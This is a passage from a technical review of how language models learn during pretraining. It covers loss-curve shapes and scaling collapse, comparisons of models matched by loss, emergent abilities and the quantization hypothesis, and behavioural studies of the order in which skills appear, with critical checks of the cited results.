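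A rise that looks gradual when plotted against tokens can look abrupt when plotted against the logarithm of tokens. The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also changes, from doubling intervals to equal ones after step 512. Comparing checkpoints cannot show when between two checkpoints a change happened or how long it took. If a measure jumps between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, the change may have taken the whole thousand steps or only a few.

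## Evidence from loss curves: do larger models take the same path faster?

Loss curves only partly support the idea that larger models take the same path faster, meaning that they reach the same losses in fewer tokens and behave like smaller models whenever their losses are equal. Curves from different sizes have the same shape if developers set up training in a particular way, and models with equal loss make mostly similar predictions. But a large model also reaches losses that a much smaller one would never reach in practice.

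### The shape of the curve

A pretraining loss curve starts near the value for random guessing, falls steeply and then slows down sharply. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, plotted such curves with logarithmic scales on both axes and found two nearly straight lines, a steep one followed by a shallow one. They call the bend between them loss deceleration. After the bend, the loss at step T is roughly

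L(T) = L_d × (t_d / T)^r

Here t_d is the step where the bend occurs, L_d is the loss at that step, and r is the slope of the shallow line. The team trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters and fitted the same formula to two existing OLMo models. The last column of the table follows from r.

| Model | Loss at the bend | Step of the bend | Slope r | Final loss | Fall in loss when training doubles |
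|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 3.88 | 0.9% |
| 37M | 3.60 | 5,900 | 0.016 | 3.40 | 1.1% |
| 78M | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.020 | 3.15 | 1.4% |
| 144M | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 2.99 | 1.6% |
| 285M | 3.14 | 5,300 | 0.025 | 2.87 | 1.7% |
| 472M | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.80 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.40 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 2.03 | 3.6% |

Larger models reach the bend at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards, but they do not reach it much sooner. Mircea and colleagues describe all three measures as improving steadily with size, but the 472M model bends at a slightly higher loss than the 285M model, and OLMo 7B bends later than OLMo 1B. They attribute the later bend to OLMo 7B's longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises), which lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. The timing of the bend therefore probably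 depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as on size.

The fitted formula also gives a rough idea of how far larger models can be said to take the same path faster. By the formula, the 144M model would match the 285M model's final loss after about 1.3 million steps, around five times the length of its own run, which is slow but imaginable. The 14M model would need about a trillion steps to reach a loss of 3.16, where the 472M model has only just reached its bend. The fit is unreliable that far outside its data, and small models may stop improving altogether late in training. Still, for practical purposes, the smaller model's path clearly ends well before the larger model's.

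### Curves that coincide

To compare the shapes of whole curves, researchers first have to put them on the same scale, because a larger model usually trains for longer and ends at a lower loss. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, measured progress as the fraction x of the run completed and divided the loss by its final value:

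ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L₀) / (L(T) − L₀)

T is the full length of the run, and L₀ is an estimate of the loss that would remain no matter how large the model or how long its training. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. If the curves for different model sizes also coincide before that point, they "collapse", a term borrowed from statistical physics.

The team tested this on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The models had about 10 to 80 million parameters. Some predicted the next token in computer-generated images, and others predicted moves in records of chess games. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves varied about as much between model sizes as the loss of a single size varied between random seeds. With a learning rate that decayed to zero, the variation between sizes dropped below the variation between seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

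A short calculation explains why curves might collapse. Suppose that a model with p parameters has the following loss after training on t tokens:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

The second term shrinks with more training and the third with more parameters. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on size or on tokens, since compute is 6tp. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

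μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν)

If every model trains for its own best length, then t^(−μ) = r p^(−ν) at the end of each run, where r now stands for ν/μ. At fraction x of the run, the training term is x^(−μ) times larger than at the end. Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The number of parameters cancels out, so models of all sizes follow the same curve. For example, if μ and ν are both 0.3, every model's removable loss a tenth of the way through its run is about 1.5 times its final value.

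This argument covers a constant learning rate. For other schedules, Qiu and colleagues add a model of the noise from training on small batches. In their experiments, the ratio of this noise to the removable loss depended on the fraction of the run completed and hardly at all on model size. Changing the schedule therefore changes the shared curve, but models of different sizes still follow the same one.

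The collapse breaks easily if training length or learning rate is scaled poorly with model size. In the chess runs, the best training length grew as model size to the power 1.02. When the team used a power of 1.2 instead, larger models trained for too long relative to smaller ones, and the curves separated. In a simpler type of network, using the same learning rate for every width also separated the curves, even at sizes where the final loss barely changed.

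None of these experiments used ordinary text. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the test to language models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The team, from the chip company Cerebras, found that the curves coincide if three things are the same at every size. One is the shape of the learning-rate schedule and another is the number of training tokens per parameter. The third is the timescale of the optimizer, AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Because of this shrinking, old updates fade, and the parameters amount to a weighted average of recent ones. As a fraction of the whole run, the length of this memory is

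τ = B / (ηλD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the strength of the shrinking and D the total number of training tokens. In a 610M model, the team varied η, λ and B separately. Runs with the same τ had very similar curves, whichever of the three they had changed.

Models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters followed approximately one loss curve when trained with 20 tokens per parameter and roughly equal τ, although the largest run used about a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. Bergsma and colleagues then trained a model family called Celerity under these conditions and used the shared curve as a reference. In the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault made the loss drift from the reference well before the raw loss curve visibly turned upward. Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained with different tokens per parameter and τ at different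 sizes, do not follow a single curve.

When the rescaled loss curves of a small and a large model collapse onto one curve, both models have made the same relative progress halfway through their runs. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model 30 times larger trains on 30 times as much text, so it takes 30 times as many tokens to reach that point.

By these criteria, the loss curves of the suites that most checkpoint studies use should not collapse. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, and every OPT model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest models in each suite had far more tokens per parameter than the largest. Bergsma and colleagues found that raising the number of tokens per parameter makes a rescaled curve drop earlier and stay flat for longer. A difference in shape between the curves of small and large Pythia models may therefore come from tokens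 per parameter, and does not by itself show that size changes the course of learning.

### Models matched by loss

Two models can have the same loss and still differ in what they get right. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) looked for such differences in six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers obtained 18 to 36 checkpoints per model from its developers, far more than Meta had made public. Because batch sizes differed between models, they compared checkpoints that had used the same compute or had the same perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08.

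They first tracked the perplexity of the correct token across checkpoints at 102,350 positions in books from Project Gutenberg. Their rules classified about 60 per cent of the tokens by whether perplexity had levelled off, was still falling or was rising. Tokens that had levelled off in the 1.3B model after a tenth of its training had also levelled off in the larger models. These were mostly function words, punctuation and the later parts of words. Tokens that had levelled off early in the 175B model were still improving in the smaller ones.

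The trajectories for different model sizes nearly coincided when plotted against overall perplexity. The one clear exception involved tokens on which the 1.3B model got steadily worse after a tenth of its training. Larger models also got worse on these tokens at first but later improved. Part of this contrast arises because Xia's team selected the tokens for the 1.3B model's decline, but that selection doesn't explain why the larger models later improved.

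Xia and colleagues also looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. Random words and wrong answers did not work, because larger models gave even these a higher probability. They then generated text by subtracting the 30B model's probabilities from the 125M model's, removing negative values and choosing from what remained. The results were grammatical but odd. One continued "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great". Perplexity on such text rose with model size, including at three sizes not used to generate it, and it also rose with size among the separately trained GPT-Neo models.

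The 125M model kept improving on the odd text throughout training, while the 1.3B model improved at first and then got worse. Models with equal overall perplexity therefore differed in perplexity on this text, so they are similar but not interchangeable. However, the team built the text to find a disagreement, and the curves largely matched on ordinary samples from either model alone.

Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, also depended mainly on perplexity. Models of different sizes scored about the same at equal perplexity. Larger models scored higher at equal numbers of training tokens, but smaller models, except the 125M model, scored higher at equal compute. Scores on individual tasks fluctuated much more than the average.

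Du and colleagues ran a second test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on one curve when plotted against training loss. Comparing only mid-run checkpoints could have been misleading because their learning rates were still high, so the team also trained 28 smaller models, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. Those models' scores largely fell on common curves too.

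On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The 28 smaller models, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed near chance on these four, so the evidence for what happens below 2.2 comes from only three training runs.

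The threshold offers a way to reconcile two views of emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined them by model size, and Du's team replaced size with loss. When all models train on the same number of tokens, loss falls with model size N approximately as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞, N₀ and a are constants. A loss threshold η then corresponds to a minimum size, N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/a). Someone who tests only finished models would see the ability appear at that size. But a smaller model could get there too with more training, as long as its own loss can fall to η.

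Xia's team saw something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks on which only the largest finished models do well. Average accuracy rose strongly once perplexity fell below about 8, though the gain looked gradual from checkpoint to checkpoint. For most of training, the models gave both right and wrong answers increasing probability, and the probabilities diverged only near the end. Du and colleagues take this as support for a real turning point, since a model has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones before it can pass a multiple-choice test. A perplexity of 8 equals a loss of about 2.08, but its closeness to Du's threshold of 2.2 means little because the two teams used different text and tokenizers.

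### What an average can hide

The loss curve is an average over a great many tokens, and the average can move slowly while individual tokens change a lot. Mircea and colleagues measured how much the changes on different tokens cancel. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i between two checkpoints, the degree of cancellation is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel exactly. For example, if the loss falls by 0.40 on one of two tokens and rises by 0.36 on the other, the average loss falls by only 0.02, but the average absolute change is 0.38, so D is about 0.95.

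The overall improvement in loss equals M × (1 − D), where M is the average size of the changes in loss on individual tokens and D is the fraction of that change that cancels out across tokens. Around the bend in the loss curve, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduced the improvement by a factor of 1.5, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduced it by a factor of 10. Most of the slowdown therefore came from improvements on some tokens at the expense of others, which Mircea and colleagues call zero-sum learning.

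They trace this to the gradients. Around the bend, the gradients for different tokens became more opposed, so an update that lowered the loss on some tokens tended to raise it on others. It is harder to say whether this opposition causes the slowdown. Where no small change to the parameters can lower the average loss, the average gradient is zero, so the gradients for different tokens must cancel. Some rise in opposition would therefore accompany any slowdown. It is more informative that the losses on individual tokens kept changing substantially while the average barely moved, though this result comes from models with at most 472 million parameters.

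A smooth average can also hide sudden learning. For example, suppose a text contains 100 kinds of token, each making up 1 per cent of the total, and the loss on each kind drops abruptly from 5 to 1 at a different time. Each drop lowers the average by only 0.04, which is easy to miss among the fluctuations between batches. The average loss therefore falls gradually from 5 to 1, and the curve doesn't show when the model learned any particular kind.

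Something like this appears to happen in real training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Kangaslahti and colleagues' finding that smooth loss curves hide breakthroughs in particular skills, which become visible when the loss is split by type of example. A poorly chosen split mixes several breakthroughs together and produces another smooth curve. But if researchers try enough splits, some group of examples will seem to improve suddenly by chance, so a convincing breakthrough should also appear on examples not used to choose the group.

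Benchmark scores can hide opposite trends in the same way. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models got larger, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. At first the two trends offset each other, so the combined score stayed flat. This comparison across scale does not show that a single model goes through the same sequence during training.

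### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that smooth loss curves consist entirely of small, sudden gains. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarises their quantization hypothesis as the claim that a model learns discrete skills, called quanta, in the order that reduces its total loss most quickly. If some skills are useful much more often than others, learning in this way is enough to produce the observed power laws.

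Number the skills from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that the share of tokens that call for skill k is

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that each token calls for one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount Δ. If every skill is equally hard, learning the most frequent ones first brings the loss down fastest. After n skills, the loss still to be removed is Δ times the share of tokens that call for the rest:

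Δ × Σ p(k) over all k > n ≈ Δ n^(−α) / (αZ)

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills that fit in a model is proportional to its size N, and the remaining loss is proportional to N^(−α).

To derive the power law for data, suppose that a model learns a skill after training on m tokens that require it. A text of D tokens contains D × p(k) tokens that require skill k, so the rarest skill the model learns is skill n, where D × p(n) = m. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The constant α therefore sets the exponents of both power laws, and loss falls more slowly with data than with model size.

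With α = 0.5, Z is about 2.61. The remaining loss falls as N^(−1/2) with model size N and as D^(−1/3) with the amount of training data D. In the table, each skill takes 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, both invented figures.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens that call for the rarest one | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed | Tokens that call for an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
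| 100 | 0.038% | 1 million | 2.6 million | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 10 million | 83 million | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.000038% | 100 million | 2.6 billion | 0.77% |

Going from 100 skills to 10,000 takes 100 times the parameters but 1,000 times the text, because the later skills are so rare.

In this simple version, a small model and a large one learn the same skills at the same token counts until the small one runs out of capacity. But larger OPT models consistently beat smaller ones at equal token counts, which suggests that larger models also need fewer examples to learn a skill. A realistic version would need to let m fall as models grow.

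The hypothesis also assumes that skills are independent, so that learning one neither requires another nor makes it easier, and that their contributions to the loss add up. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* argues that this leaves out how skills build on one another, and reports that models usually learn combined tasks after their component tasks. If a common skill requires a rare one, the model has to learn the rare one first, so frequency alone no longer predicts when it will learn either. The loss might then fall in larger, less regular drops, although the average could still look smooth with enough skills.

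*What do Language Models Learn and When?* also points out that researchers have to identify the quanta after training, and that the groups of examples they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. The derivation gets a power law in the loss by assuming a power law in how often each skill is needed to predict text, but it doesn't explain why the data follow that pattern. Gradual learning can also produce the same smooth curve, so the curve alone cannot confirm that the underlying gains are sudden.

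### What loss leaves open

Two models can have the same loss but different skills. On a held-out text that is half prose and half computer code, a model with a loss of 3.0 on both halves has the same average as a model with 2.8 on the prose and 3.2 on the code, but the second is better at prose and worse at code. Within both OPT and Du's models, all sizes trained on the same mix of text, so large imbalances of this kind were less likely. But Shin and colleagues, whom both teams cite, found that when the training corpus changes, lower perplexity does not always mean better learning from examples in the prompt, though they tested only four tasks.

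Models with the same pretraining loss can also perform differently after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which this happened because the models had different architectures. The matched-loss results above come from prompting base models, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would compare after being trained into assistants.

Memorising a passage barely changes a model's average loss. If a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia was, memorises a 1,000-token passage, so that its loss on the passage drops from 3 to 0, its average loss over the whole training text falls by 0.00000001. Its loss on held-out text may not change at all. Two models could therefore have identical loss curves even if only one of them can recite a private document.

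Loss is calculated only from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss even if they compute those probabilities differently, so finding out whether large and small models work the same way requires measurements inside the networks.

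## Evidence from behavioural tests: the order in which skills appear

A behavioural test scores a checkpoint on one kind of prediction or question, so it can detect a skill that hardly affects the average loss. Such tests can show the order in which a model learns skills, such as whether it can copy a word before it can translate one. They can also show how much training each skill takes and whether a larger model needs less. The evidence that models learn skills in a shared order is fairly strong, at least up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence on how much training each skill takes is weaker, and larger models don't always learn a skill earlier.

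### From single words to longer phrases

The crudest way to predict the next word is to ignore the context and give every word its overall frequency in the language. This is a unigram model, and its best guess is always a very common word such as "the". An n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 words and gets its probabilities by counting:

p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) = count(w₁ … wₙ) / count(w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a corpus contains "on the" 1,000 times and "on the mat" 20 times. A trigram model (n = 3) gives "mat" a probability of 0.02 after "on the". A 5-gram model also uses the two words before "on the", so after "cat sat on the" it may give "mat" a much higher probability.

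Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely language models resemble these simple predictors at each stage of training. Their 1,418 checkpoints came from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2-style models of two sizes, and 18 small models that they trained themselves. Of those 18, six are transformers, six are Mamba models and six are RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV keep information about earlier text in a running state of fixed size, whereas a transformer uses each earlier token directly.

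The test consisted of more than 110,000 words in ordinary web sentences that do not occur in any of the models' training data. For every word, the team computed a unigram and a 5-gram probability from the corpus that the model had trained on. They also computed how similar the word's meaning was to its context, using the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the context words in a separate set of word embeddings. At each checkpoint, they then fitted a linear regression:

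log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log p₁(word) + b₂ × log p₅(word) + b₃ × similarity

Here p is the language model's probability, p₁ the unigram probability and p₅ the 5-gram probability.

All the models went through the same three phases. First b₁ rose sharply, so predictions came to resemble plain word frequencies, while b₂ stayed near or slightly below zero. Then b₁ fell and b₂ rose. In the last phase both changed more slowly. The models' correlation with each n-gram predictor, measured separately, peaked first for unigrams and later for longer n-grams. Similarity to the context had an effect from early on, even after the regression accounted for the n-grams.

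According to the paper's abstract, the three predictors explain "up to 98%" of the variance in the models' word probabilities. That figure comes from early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence and the models had learned little beyond which words are common. At that point, the predictors explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The share then dropped steeply, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but after the first steps of training it never fell below half.

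Phrase statistics capture real regularities of English, so any good predictor will match 5-grams to some extent, and such a match does not prove that a network counts phrases. The rise and later fall in the match with shorter n-grams is more informative, because a predictor that had simply improved at everything would not show it. However, word frequency still influenced the models' predictions late in training, when they gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

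The order of the phases was the same at every size and in all three architectures, although the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them earlier than the larger. Neither the number of training steps nor the number of tokens predicted the timing across families. Models trained on OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus, generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, with only a quarter as many tokens per step. Size had a clearer effect on the final correlations. Smaller models ended up almost as closely correlated with long n-grams as larger ones, but they remained more correlated with short ones.

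### Simplicity bias

Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt tested one version of this in 2023 with image classifiers. They built artificial copies of an image dataset in which each class kept the average and the pairwise correlations of its real pixels but lost all finer structure. They then trained networks on the copies and tested them on real images. At first these networks did about as well as networks trained on the real images, and they fell behind only later, so the finer structure made little difference early in training.

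In 2024, Belrose and colleagues edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another, and found that networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. They also measured the distance between Pythia's predicted probability distributions and those of unigram and bigram models. Pythia's predictions first moved closer to those of the simpler models and then moved away. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this agrees with their own results.

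N-gram length gives a definite scale of simplicity for words, but most skills have no such scale. For example, simplicity bias alone does not predict whether a model will learn to name the capital of France before it learns to form the plural of "child", because neither task is obviously simpler.

### Ninety-one tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* directly measures the order in which skills appear. It uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's currency, doing a sum and deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Another 38 tasks chain such operations together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the -ing form and capital letters. The paper tests about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training.

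The "implicit curriculum hypothesis" goes further than the quantization hypothesis by predicting that different models learn skills in a similar order and learn a composite task no earlier than its components. The main comparison used a fixed threshold of 80 per cent accuracy.

The models first learned to copy text and resolve easy pronouns. They then learned to change letters between upper and lower case, then to change word forms, and later to translate and do other tasks that require knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and most composite tasks late or not at all. Across pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which skills appeared averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

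The researchers report nine models and 45 pairs, but nine models form only 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2). The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference. Leaving it out raises the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

This consistency holds only for fixed thresholds. The models become competent at tasks in a similar order, but their scores may start to rise in different orders.

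Individual pairs also suggest that size affects the order to some extent:

| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | 0.87 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-410M | 0.64 |

OLMo 2 1B learns skills in an order closer to that of a similarly sized Pythia model than to that of OLMo 2 13B, although Pythia trained on different data. The orders for Amber and Crystal agree at 0.87 despite the models' different mixes of prose and code. In these pairs, a large difference in size changed the order more than a difference in training data did. Part of the effect may come from tasks that only the small models fail, because those tasks tie for last place in the small models' rankings.

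The prediction about composite tasks was less accurate. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three, so 29 per cent of cases broke the predicted order. The researchers do not explain why there are 76 cases, when testing 38 composite tasks in nine models would give 342. Counting ties as following the order favours the hypothesis, because a composite task and its components can easily emerge at the same checkpoint when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

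All three clear reversals involved giving the first letter of a word. Some composite tasks of this kind have a shortcut. For example, "hola" and "hello" start with the same letter, so a model asked for the first letter of the English translation of "hola" can answer correctly without translating it.

### Predicting learning curves from function vectors

The same study tested whether a model's internal activity reveals when it learned a task. Its tool is the function vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model does internally to perform a particular task. To compute one, researchers give the model many prompts that contain examples of the task, keep those that it answers correctly, and average an internal vector taken at the last position before the answer:

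v = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of correctly answered prompts and h(xᵢ) is the internal vector for prompt i. Todd and colleagues, who introduced function vectors in 2024, took h from a few attention heads that strongly affected the answer. The researchers in the newer study instead used the whole vector at one layer for eight of the nine models.

They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its accuracy curve from the curves of the model's other tasks:

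predicted accuracy at step t = Σ wⱼ × (accuracy on task j at step t)

The weights w are the same at every step and depend on how close the function vectors are. The similarity of tasks i and j is exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Averaged over 26 composite tasks, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. A predicted curve with the right shape can score well on this measure even if its level is wrong. For example, a prediction that was always half the true accuracy would score 1. The average error in accuracy, which does reflect the level, ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. Neither measure improved steadily with model size. OLMo 2 7B had the smallest error, and OLMo 2 13B had the highest squared correlation.

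Much of the method's success seems to depend on having closely related tasks in the set, such as the French and Spanish versions of "translate into English and write in capitals". When the researchers used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error grew by 13.5 points, and for OLMo 2 7B it tripled from 7 to 21. Computing a function vector also requires correct answers, so researchers can do it only once a model can perform the task. They can then reconstruct how the skill developed without testing every earlier checkpoint, but the experiment does not show that they could predict a new skill before it appears.

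### Word forms before word meanings?

Checkpoints tens of billions of tokens apart miss the earliest learning. Michaelov and colleagues trained small models that went through all their n-gram phases within about 2 billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models began to assign higher probability to correct word forms than to incorrect ones by about 100 million tokens. This was true of both the 70M and the 12B model, so size made little visible difference to when it started. The gap levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, when correct forms were roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as incorrect ones.

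The team also compared each test word's internal vector with its vector at the final checkpoint. In Pythia, these vectors began to approach their final directions well after 1 billion tokens and settled after about 100 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. This is plausible, but the vector comparison is a poor measure of meaning, because a vector can represent a word's meaning long before it stops changing.

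The length of the run may also affect when the vectors settle. They settled about a third of the way through pretraining in both Pythia and OLMo 3, after about 100 billion of 300 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion in OLMo 3. If meaning took a fixed amount of text to learn, OLMo 3 should have settled much earlier in its run. It seems more likely that the measure partly depends on the learning-rate schedule, since vectors move less as the rate falls.

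### Common numbers and rare ones

A model can learn a skill for some inputs long before others. Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia does better on questions about things that appear often in its training text. They used multiplication problems such as "What is 24 times 7?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. At each checkpoint they tested, they compared the model's average accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared in the training text so far. They ran similar tests with addition and with trivia questions. For the trivia questions, they counted passages containing all the important names in the question and answer.

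They report that a clear link between frequency and accuracy appears only after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. However, their own multiplication results show a more gradual change. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common and least common tenths of first numbers, for prompts with four worked examples.

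| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

In the two larger models, the gap had already reached about 30 points by step 39,000 and kept widening for most of the run, with no sign of a sudden start at step 65,000. The difference between model sizes is much clearer, because the 1B model's gap hardly changed after step 39,000. But the size at which the gap opens depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the 2.8B model's gap at the end of the run was only 4 points, compared with 42 for the 12B model.

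The small models get almost every problem wrong, which leaves them little room to do better on common numbers, so their narrow gaps don't show that frequency is unimportant to them. In the larger models, frequency may not cause the whole gap, since common numbers include many small and round ones, which are easier to multiply. The experiments also used the deduplicated Pythia models, which began repeating their training data around step 99,000, and this repetition may have contributed to the rise between steps 91,000 and 117,000.

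### The fit to human reading

People tend to spend longer on words they do not expect. Psycholinguists express how unexpected a word is as its surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), and use language models to supply the probability. They fit one regression to human reading times using baseline features of the text, and another that also includes surprisal. The model's fit to human reading is the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a regression accounts for the data:

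fit = LL(baseline + surprisal) − LL(baseline)

Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that the predictions of Pythia models of every size fit human reading times better until about 2 billion tokens of training, then worse, even as the models' loss kept falling. Among fully trained models, larger ones generally fit reading times less well than smaller ones. Oh and colleagues traced much of this to rare words, for which larger models fit reading times especially poorly late in training, probably because a large model can predict an unusual name that still slows a human reader down.

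Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, argue that the figure of 2 billion tokens is a coincidence. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and tested them, along with Pythia, on three collections of eye-tracking data and one of self-paced reading data. Different models fit the reading data best at very different token counts, usually around when specialised attention heads, including induction heads, appeared. One eye-tracking collection did not show this pattern.

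To test whether the heads cause the decline in fit, Aoyama and Wilcox also switched off individual heads. The effect on the fit varied with the model, checkpoint and reading data. However, making it harder for the heads to form during training reduced the later decline. This is better evidence of a causal link, though changing training in this way may affect much else in the model.

The peaks for Pythia models of different sizes may also be further apart than they appear. The public checkpoints nearest the peak come after 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so two models could reach their best fit at quite different points and still seem to peak together.

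### Errors that last

If early predictions depend mostly on neighbouring words, a model may learn the wrong preference where those words are misleading. To look for such errors, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026, *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*) trained a 12-layer OPT-style model on 100 million words. They tested its checkpoints on all 67 grammatical categories of BLiMP, each with 1,000 sentence pairs.

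In 34 categories the model favoured the grammatical sentences early in training, and in all of these it still did so at the end. In nine others it came to favour them later in training. In the remaining 24 it favoured the ungrammatical sentences early on, and in 23 of these it still did so at the end.

One category includes the sentences "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to". The second is ungrammatical because its last "to" has no object. But "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does in a large corpus of American English, so a bigram model would assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence. Manna and colleagues suggest that the language model learns this preference while it behaves roughly like a bigram model and then fails to unlearn it. This fits with the n-gram phases and with the extra weight that even well-trained models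 give to common words.

The evidence for this explanation is still preliminary. The team judged by hand which sentence a bigram model would favour, without building one. They considered 14 of the 24 error categories suitable for this judgement, and 12 of those fitted the explanation. They also sorted the categories by comparing total perplexity on the two kinds of sentence, so a few very improbable sentences can outweigh a majority of pairs that the model gets right.

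The model was weak, with an average accuracy below that of an ordinary 5-gram model in earlier published results. The listed warm-up of 32,000 steps is longer than the whole run of 30,800, so if the listing is correct, the learning rate never reached its peak. The errors may have lasted partly because training was short and slow. Because the experiment used only one model and one seed, it provides no evidence about whether larger models make the same errors or recover from them sooner.

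### Skills that get worse

Larger models score worse than smaller ones on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. In 2023, Michaelov and Bergen looked for a similar decline during training and found eight tasks on which Pythia-12B got worse as it trained. On five of these, scores fell more for larger Pythia models than for smaller ones, even though the larger models were better overall. One such task is to complete a famous saying with an unusual ending. Another is to answer questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception.

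Both tasks penalise a model for reproducing text that is common in its training data. More training and more parameters make the familiar ending easier to recall, but the model has to follow the instruction rather than give that ending. Michaelov and colleagues connect such failures to their n-gram results, because larger and longer-trained models still predict frequent phrases even when those phrases are wrong.

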